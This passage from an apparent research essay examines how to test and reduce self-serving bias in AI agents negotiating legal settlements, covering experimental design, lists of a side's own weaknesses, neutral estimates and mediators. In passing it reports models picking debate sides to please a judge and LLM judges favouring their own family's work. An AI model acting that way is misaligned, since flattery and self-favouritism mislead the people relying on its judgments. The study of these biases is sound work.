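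Suppose going to the judge would cost each side $3,000, or $6,000 in total. A plaintiff's agent that expects $42,000 would accept no less than $39,000, and a defendant's agent that expects to lose $34,000 would pay no more than $37,000. Under the optimism condition, this pair has no bargaining range. These runs are strong evidence of a bias, but only weak evidence that the average gap exceeds the costs, because $6,000 lies inside the confidence interval.

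Individual pairs will also differ from the average. If the predictions follow a bell curve and the experimenter pairs agents at random, the difference between the two predictions in a pair has a standard deviation of about $14,100 and will exceed $6,000 in about 56% of pairs. Even with no bias, random error would push the difference above $6,000 in about 34% of pairs, so a high rate of failure is not enough to show that the bias prevents deals.

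The experimenter should also keep the sign of each difference. Babcock and colleagues kept it because a plaintiff who expects $50,000 more than the defendant is in a very different position from one who expects $50,000 less. In the example, the average absolute difference would be about $11,300 even if neither side were biased.

### Choosing the costs and the number of cases

The test's ability to detect lost deals depends largely on the costs of the dispute. In the first round of the accident case, a settlement saved the two sides $50,000. At that level, the invented gap would leave no bargaining range in fewer than one pair in 500, and the experimenter would learn almost nothing from the deal rate. The experimenter would learn more by setting costs close to the expected gap. Running the test at several cost levels would also show whether failures become more common where the optimism condition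 predicts.

Failures may be rare even then, as they were in the supply-chain game, where about 1% of negotiations ended without a deal. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take roughly 800 negotiations in each timing group at the usual levels of significance and power. Running these with agents would cost little compared with recruiting the 3,200 students a human study would need.

More runs on one file can't show whether the result applies to other disputes. If the true role gap varies between files with a standard deviation of $4,000, 100 runs per side on one file would estimate the average gap across such disputes with a standard error of about $4,200. Five runs per side on each of 20 files would reduce that to about $1,700 with the same number of runs.

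Cho and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each role while letting some cases score higher overall than others. Differences between cases accounted for about 18% of the variation that the roles didn't explain. A test for gaps between roles would also need to let the size of the gap vary from case to case.

### Advocacy that passes for belief

An agent might inflate its private answer because it is still arguing for its side. Public positions are an especially poor guide to what a model would say otherwise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' views on moral and political questions, then let the models choose a side to defend before a judge described as likely to disagree with those views. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge.

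To establish the models' earlier views, Carro and colleagues asked each question five times, took the most common answer and then reworded the question. They discarded a question if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. A test of self-serving bias should also repeat and reword its questions, but it should keep the unstable cases, because a role is most likely to matter when a dispute is ambiguous. The experimenter can average the estimates over several wordings instead.

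To control for advocacy, the experimenter can tell the agent that its own principal will rely on the estimate when deciding whether to accept an offer. An inflated number would then hurt the principal, so a loyal agent has reason to be accurate. If the gap between roles stays the same, tactical exaggeration is a poor explanation for it. Spamann found no reduction in human bias when he reminded law students that predicting a ruling requires a more neutral view than arguing for a side.

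Another control is to release the agent from its role and ask again. Egli Anthonioz and colleagues explain that a bias driven by a goal should disappear once the goal changes, whereas one that comes from fitting the evidence into a coherent story should persist. The bias persisted among the mock prosecutors and defenders that Engel and Glockner studied. For a model, the experimenter should do this in a copy of the conversation made before any bargaining, because an agent that has already bargained may simply be staying consistent with its own arguments.

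### Playing a character

A model told that it is the plaintiff's lawyer might imitate how such a lawyer would answer. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving models a personality in the prompt biased them in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reviews research finding that personas can also change moral decisions, and notes that most such studies vary one trait without controlling the others. "Plaintiff's lawyer" combines a side with a profession, and may also carry assumptions about the lawyer's politics.

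The experimenter can separate the side from the character by using four prompts:

| | No side | Plaintiff's side |
|---|---|---|
| **No character** | Read the file | Read the file and negotiate for the plaintiff |
| **Lawyer** | Read the file as a lawyer | Read the file as the plaintiff's lawyer |

The test would use matching prompts for the defendant. If a gap between the two sides appears only when the agent plays a lawyer, it probably comes from that role. If the gap also appears when the agent isn't playing a lawyer, being assigned a side is enough to produce it.

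Asking neutral readers what a typical plaintiff's lawyer would predict would also help. If they say $42,000, the same as the plaintiff's agents in the example, the agents may be imitating such a lawyer, though the match could be a coincidence. A principal who relies on the agent's advice would lose money whether the agent is imitating a lawyer or is itself biased. But if it is imitating one, asking for the estimate outside the role might fix the problem.

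### Wording that favours one side

A case file that describes the plaintiff's injuries vividly will probably raise both sides' estimates. That changes the error in the estimates but shouldn't by itself create a gap between the roles, since both sides read the same words. The role instructions are a greater risk because they differ. "You represent the injured cyclist" and "You represent the insurance company" invite different amounts of sympathy before the agent has read any evidence.

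The two instructions should therefore be identical except for the party's name. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* described its agents as representatives of the parties and removed any mention of gender, to limit the influence of particular personas. Naming a party might itself draw attention to that party, so some neutral readers should see a sentence that mentions the plaintiff without assigning a side. If their estimates rise as much as those of the plaintiff's agents, the mention is responsible for the rise.

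The order in which the two sides are heard can also affect the result. Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns, and Suttle and Lillis varied the order of the parties' arguments to check for a similar effect in legal decisions. Half of the files should present the plaintiff's evidence first and half the defendant's. Sealed simultaneous offers remove the advantage of moving first, but if the agents also exchange messages, each side should open half of the negotiations.

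### Copies of one model

When one model plays both sides, the role gap won't reveal mistakes that its copies share. Researchers could find those mistakes by comparing the copies' estimates with the judge's award, or by using models from other developers as neutral readers.

Copies of a model may also bargain unusually well or badly with each other. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, GPT-4 reached agreement in 28% of its negotiations with itself and 42% of those with other models, while Claude 2 reached agreement in 61% with itself and 50% with other models. These models are now very old, but their opposite results are a good reason to test both kinds of pairing.

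Another option is to replace one side with a program, as Zhang and colleagues did in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. Their program follows fixed rules to change its concessions when the agent shares evidence or reveals a weakness, so any extra failures in the early group must come from the agent under test. However, the program has no biased view of its own, so this design can't show what happens when two partisan agents negotiate.

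If a language model reads the transcripts, for example to label messages as advocacy, it should come from a different model family from the negotiating agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored the handling of customer complaints, and each favoured its own family's work the most, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. GPT-4o showed no such favouritism when it judged written reasoning in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), but that check had only 54 samples per model, and the paper still recommends an outside judge or several judges.

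### Estimates that do not guide decisions

A role gap won't prevent a deal if the agents ignore their own estimates when they bargain. In the foraging game from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, for example, agents' views on credit and blame had little relation to how far they compromised.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* describes a method that could also be used to check whether an agent's offers are consistent with its estimate of the award. Before each message, the agents in the study wrote a private note of the terms they would accept, and the researchers counted how often the next offer was consistent with that note. The rates ranged from 79% to 91% when models negotiated with themselves.

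The experimenter can also copy the conversation and end each copy with a different final offer. A plaintiff's agent that expects $42,000 from the judge and faces $3,000 in costs should refuse anything below $39,000 if its only aim is to maximize the expected payoff. If it accepts $34,000, either its prediction has little influence on its decisions or it is willing to give up at least $5,000 to avoid the risk of a trial.

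Changing the estimate itself would give stronger evidence. The experimenter could give each agent an outside expert's assessment of either $32,000 or $42,000, chosen at random, and see whether the agents' demands vary with the figure. If they do, a biased estimate could plausibly prevent a deal. If they don't, an agent with a large role gap might still settle as often as an unbiased one.

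## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Experimenters can change an agent's estimate by giving it a better one, but principals usually lack one, so they need a way to make the agent's own estimate less partisan. The most successful method so far with human negotiators is to have each side list the weaknesses of its own case before bargaining.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues tried this in 1997 with the road-accident file. Their participants were 98 MBA students, 70 at the University of Chicago and 28 at the University of Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All the students learned which side they were on and read the 27-page file. Students in 23 of the 49 pairs, chosen at random, then received an extra instruction.

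The instruction first warned the students that "disputants don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case," so the judge's ruling comes as an unpleasant surprise. The award is often lower than plaintiffs expected and often higher than defendants expected. The instruction then asked the students to think carefully about their weaknesses and ended, "In the space below, please list the weaknesses in your own case." The other side never saw the lists.

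| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed to settle** | 35% | 4% |
| **Average rounds, counting a failure as seven** | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| **Legal costs of both sides together** | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| **Role gap in predicted award** | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The 35% represents nine pairs and the 4% represents one. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but with only 23 pairs, the true failure rate after writing a list could be as high as about 22%. Babcock and colleagues conclude that these students showed no self-serving bias, but the 95% confidence interval around the remaining role gap of $4,676 runs from about −$8,000 to $17,000, so the list may have removed the bias or only reduced it.

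Most of the savings came from preventing impasses. Leaving out the failures, the pairs without a list took 2.5 rounds on average to settle, and the pairs with one took 2.2. (The list may have sped things up more than this suggests, because the second group presumably includes some difficult pairs that would otherwise have failed.)

### What else the list changed

Among the pairs without a list, those whose predictions of the judge's award were further apart took longer to settle. Babcock and colleagues found no such relationship among the pairs with a list, even though their predictions still differed. The published standard errors imply that the difference between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions varied more from pair to pair with a list (a standard deviation of about $29,000) than without one (about $20,000). But with a list, the defendant was as likely as the plaintiff to expect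 the higher award.

Babcock and colleagues infer that the list shrank the bias and made the remaining disagreement less harmful. Perhaps students trusted their predictions less after writing down reasons to doubt them, so that a plaintiff who still expected $50,000 no longer refused $35,000. They may also have bargained less aggressively for reasons unrelated to their predictions about the judge. Or larger disagreements may still have made settlement harder, but 23 pairs, most of which settled quickly, were too few to show it.

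If the list affected more than the predictions, something other than the smaller role gap caused part of the fall in impasses. The trial is therefore better evidence that the list reduces impasses than that the role gap caused them.

The trial also can't show whether the effect came from the warning in the instruction or from writing the list, because no group read the warning without writing a list. A plaintiff who has just read that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect can lower her guess without thinking about the evidence.

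The participants were business students, and the exercise left out many complications of real lawsuits, such as a defendant's worry about setting a precedent. No participant negotiated for a client, and Babcock and colleagues list agency relationships among the complications on which they had no data.

### Warnings and later trials

The team's earlier research makes it less likely that the warning alone was responsible. Telling disputants about self-serving bias changed neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A warning could even do harm if it gives each side a new reason to dismiss what the other says.

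Research on other biases has found similar results. Stark and Milyavsky cite experiments in which telling people to weigh the evidence impartially had no effect, while asking them to consider why they might be wrong often helped.

Not every exercise of this kind works. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein said that writing an essay about the other side's point of view had failed to remove the bias. He said that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit", which is more modest than a fall from 35% to 4% would suggest. The list may work better because it should include some weaknesses that the writer accepts, while an essay about the opponent's view may contain only arguments she thinks she can answer. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared the two exercises closely.

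Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar prompt to half of the 468 law students who played lawyers in the accident case. The prompt reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, even among students with a high need for closure, but their judgments of a fair settlement stayed biased. This may be because a plaintiff's lawyer can learn from her list that the judge may rule against her client and still think the client deserves the money.

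The result is discouraging because, in the 1993 experiment, fairness judgments predicted impasse slightly better than predictions of the award did. Babcock and colleagues also asked their MBA students what settlement would be fair, but published only the results for the students' predictions. Their list may have prevented impasses without changing the students' views of fairness, or it may have changed those views too.

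Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers in actual cases but failed to reproduce the 1997 result. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers resist the correction because they have more invested in a real case. The lawyers may also have already known the weaknesses in their cases after months of work, and if so, they would have learned nothing new from a list.

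### Reading the file before taking a side

A language model can read the file in a conversation that mentions no side, write down an estimate, and only then learn whom it represents. People in a real dispute can't do this because they already know which side they are on and can't forget it. As Babcock and colleagues point out, the motorcyclist and the driver would have known from the beginning who had hit whom.

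Learning their sides only after reading the case file helped students settle the accident case, though less clearly in the replication, but it did not remove the bias in Paese and Yonker's wage dispute. None of the studies above tried this on AI agents, so whether the order matters to a model that can reread the whole file at any time is untested.

A principal could avoid that problem by getting the estimate from a separate copy of the model that is never told which side the principal is on. In the invented example from the previous section, the average agents' own estimates left them no bargaining range. If both agents instead use the neutral readers' estimate of $37,000, and going to the judge would cost each side $3,000, the plaintiff's agent will accept anything above $34,000 and the defendant's agent will pay up to $40,000.

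The file will often reveal which side the user is on. A user who asks what "my accident" is worth has told the model whom to sympathise with. Replacing the names with "Party A" and "Party B" would hide which side the user is on, but it wouldn't supply missing evidence. If the user put the file together, it may contain all of the user's photographs and none of the opponent's, and even a neutral reader would then overestimate the strength of the user's case.

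The negotiating agent also has to use the estimate. It might reread the file as the plaintiff's representative and convince itself that a higher number is right. The principal could prevent this by fixing the agent's limit in advance, but then the agent couldn't respond to a damaging document that came up during the negotiation. Sending the new document to the neutral copy for a fresh estimate might solve this, though it would cause some delay.

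### Asking a model for its weaknesses

Asking an agent to list its weaknesses takes only a paragraph in its prompt. But the 1997 wording would be a poor choice, because it indicates which way each side should adjust, and models are good at following hints.

Suppose both sides' agents already expect $37,000, so there is no bias to correct. After reading the instruction, the plaintiff's agent lowers its estimate to $32,000 and the defendant's agent raises its own to $42,000. With costs of $3,000 each, the plaintiff's agent will now accept anything above $29,000 and the defendant's agent will pay up to $45,000. They will settle easily and the deal rate will look very good, but the plaintiff may get only $30,000 for a case worth $37,000.

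A trial on models should therefore ask for the list without saying how judges usually rule, and check the new estimates against those of neutral readers. It would also need a group that writes an equally long summary of the file, in case any extra writing changes the estimate. Warnings failed with people partly because people thought themselves immune, and a model may or may not react in the same way, so another group should read a warning but write no list.

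### Feedback on the value of a deal

Researchers have tested other ways to improve how models bargain and judge, but none targeted the bias that comes from representing a side. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) gave buyers a formula for scoring possible deals. The score adds the buyer's share of the available gains, how far the buyer has moved the price from the seller's opening offer, and how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. The three parts have roughly equal weights, which the researchers fitted to the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

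Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera and the seller opens at $550. If the buyer estimates the seller's cost at $400, a price of $450 would give the buyer half of the gains ($50 out of $100) and two-thirds of the possible reduction in price ($100 out of $150). To calculate these shares, the agent has to estimate the seller's cost, which agents without the formula often didn't do.

Oh and colleagues compared these buyers with buyers that had only been told to reason before acting:

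| Deals reached | Reasoning only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Older buyers, Gemini 1.5 Pro as seller, several items** | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| **Newer buyers, DeepSeek-V3.2 as seller, single item** | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| **Newer buyers, DeepSeek-V3.2 as seller, several items** | 92.0% | 96.1% |

Some of the older models improved a lot, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 63.2% to 99.8% when buying a single item. The newer buyers, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had much less room to improve. Most of their gain when buying several items came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, which rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. Fine-tuning that model on negotiations that people preferred, instead of giving it the feedback, raised its rate to 93.1%.

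Feedback of this kind might help an agent that turns down a profitable deal because the price seems unfair, since the score shows what the deal is worth. It would probably not help an agent that misjudges what a court will award. A plaintiff's agent that expects an award of $42,000 and faces $3,000 in costs will calculate that accepting $37,000 leaves it $2,000 worse off than going to court. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a biased prediction, and the feedback may only make the agent more confident in refusing.

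Oh and colleagues also gave the feedback only to buyers, and they acknowledge that they neglected the seller's aims. If both agents scored themselves on how far they moved the price, they might well concede more slowly and reach fewer deals.

### Breaking a judgment into parts

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to stop models from favouring their own writing. They used scores from two other models to find pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality. Each of 20 models then chose between its own answer and one of nearly equal quality, once in each order. To allow for general preferences in style, they subtracted how often the model consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

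LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of these pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others' answers, and three were close to neutral, so a remedy that pushed every model away from its own work would make many of them more biased.

The researchers had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then go with the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested, all of which strongly favoured themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average fall for the other three must have been less than 20%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

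A negotiating agent could do something similar by estimating fault, the seriousness of the injuries and the likely damages one at a time. But the result may not transfer well. Separate questions can keep a judge of writing from letting a preference for a familiar style affect its ratings of accuracy and logic. In the accident case, people were biased in how they weighed each argument, so separate questions might just produce several biased answers.

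Taking the majority of several answers can amplify a bias that affects all of them. If a judge favours its own side 60% of the time on each of five independent questions, the majority will favour that side 68% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that their procedure reduced the bias in practice, but showing that it also works with assigned sides would take a separate test.

### Adapting to the other side's idea of fairness

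The remedies above try to correct an agent's judgment. An older approach instead makes agents flexible enough to settle despite disagreeing. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained programs to play simple games in which different principles of fairness favor different outcomes. Cooperation suffered badly when two programs each followed a single fixed principle and those principles differed.

The researchers then gave each program a set of principles it would accept. If a program detected that its partner was following a different principle, it drew again at random from its own set. It punished its partner only for behaviour that a disagreement about fairness could not explain. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had no principle in common, and cooperation improved significantly even if only one program was flexible.

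That flexibility can leave a player open to exploitation. In the game where the two players get either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, suppose the first player accepts either outcome and the second insists on equality. The first player will get 2, which is better than the zero both get in a deadlock, but a more stubborn player might have got 4. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between avoiding failed bargains and avoiding exploitation, and their method doesn't remove it.

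Their programs knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of impartial principles. A language-model agent can come up with its own principles, and a self-serving principle will rarely sound self-serving. A teachers' union, for example, appeals to a principle when it compares its members' pay with pay in the best-paid districts. An agent that adapted to every such appeal would give the most to the most partisan opponent. It might do better to ask whether the opponent would accept the same principle if the sides were reversed, although a sincere partisan may wrongly say yes.

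### Neutral estimates, arbitrators and mediators

Loewenstein suggests using the bias instead of fighting it, according to Scientific American. The same bias that prevents two people from settling makes them more willing to let an arbitrator decide, because each is convinced that a neutral person would take their side.

If a language model can arbitrate for $200 a side, a failed negotiation wastes $400 instead of thousands. But under the optimism condition, cheap arbitration leaves no bargaining range when the two sides' predictions differ by more than $400, so pairs that would have settled may now go to arbitration. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of this from New Jersey's compulsory arbitration of car-accident claims. Most of the arbitrated cases would have been expected to settle anyway, and the programme had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or legal costs.

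A neutral estimate that binds nobody would leave the two sides to make their own deal. Suppose both agents move their predictions some fraction w of the way towards the estimate. If they started at P and D, the new role gap is:

(1 − w)(P − D)

With the invented predictions of $42,000 and $34,000, the gap is $8,000 and the combined costs are $6,000. If both sides move a quarter of the way toward the estimate, the gap falls to $6,000, which is enough to make a deal possible. The remaining gap doesn't depend on the value of the estimate, so an inaccurate estimate can close it just as well as an accurate one. Accuracy does affect the price, however. An estimate that is $10,000 too high would still produce a settlement, but the defendant would pay too much, so each principal has good reason to care who supplies it.

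The agents also have to take the shared estimate seriously. Stark and Milyavsky cite research showing that negotiators discount a proposal simply because it came from the other side, and agents might likewise discount an estimate from the opponent's model. A shared estimate may also do little to reduce bias about fairness, for the same reason that a list of weaknesses did little.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), a language model acts as mediator in simulated disputes. After the parties state their positions, the mediator uses a prepared set of facts to draft a proposal that sets out the points in dispute, the legal grounds and a solution. The parties then bargain over that draft. The draft resembles a shared neutral estimate, but it depends on someone having already established the facts. To test whether it reduces bias, an experimenter would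 have to ask both parties for private predictions with and without it.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) uses a model to talk privately with each person before a human mediator meets them. Its two studies compared the model with a human mediator in preparing people for a dispute between roommates. Private conversations could help each side see the weaknesses in its case, but the paper also stresses guarding against sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. A mediator that told both roommates they were right would widen the role gap.

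### When only one side becomes more candid

In the 1997 trial, either both students in a pair listed their weaknesses or neither did. The trial therefore can't show what happens when only one negotiator does this, as when a principal improves only her own agent.

The students kept their lists private, so writing one revealed nothing to the other side. A negotiator who wrote a list when the other side did not would lose only whatever bargaining advantage her sincere overconfidence had given her.

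Candour towards the opponent costs more. Suppose both sides correctly expect an award of $37,500 and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff will accept no less than $27,500 and the defendant will pay no more than $47,500. If they settle halfway between these limits, the price is $37,500. But if the plaintiff's agent mentions weaknesses in her case that the defendant had overlooked, and the defendant lowers his prediction to $30,000, he will pay no more than $40,000. The plaintiff's limit stays the same, so the halfway point drops to $33,750 and she receives $3,750 less.

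Agents may be prone to this mistake, as the overgenerous sellers in the car-sale experiment by Cosentino and colleagues suggest. An agent that can see a list of its own weaknesses could easily disclose one at the wrong moment. It would be safer for a separate copy of the agent to write the list, revise the estimate, and pass only the resulting limit to the negotiator. The principal could still read the list before deciding whether to accept an offer.

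Babcock and colleagues proposed that courts ask both litigants for a list at existing pretrial conferences or in court-ordered mediation. A marketplace where agents negotiate could require the same of every agent that joins. Neither agent would have to show its list to the other, and no principal would be the only one negotiating with a less optimistic view of its case.
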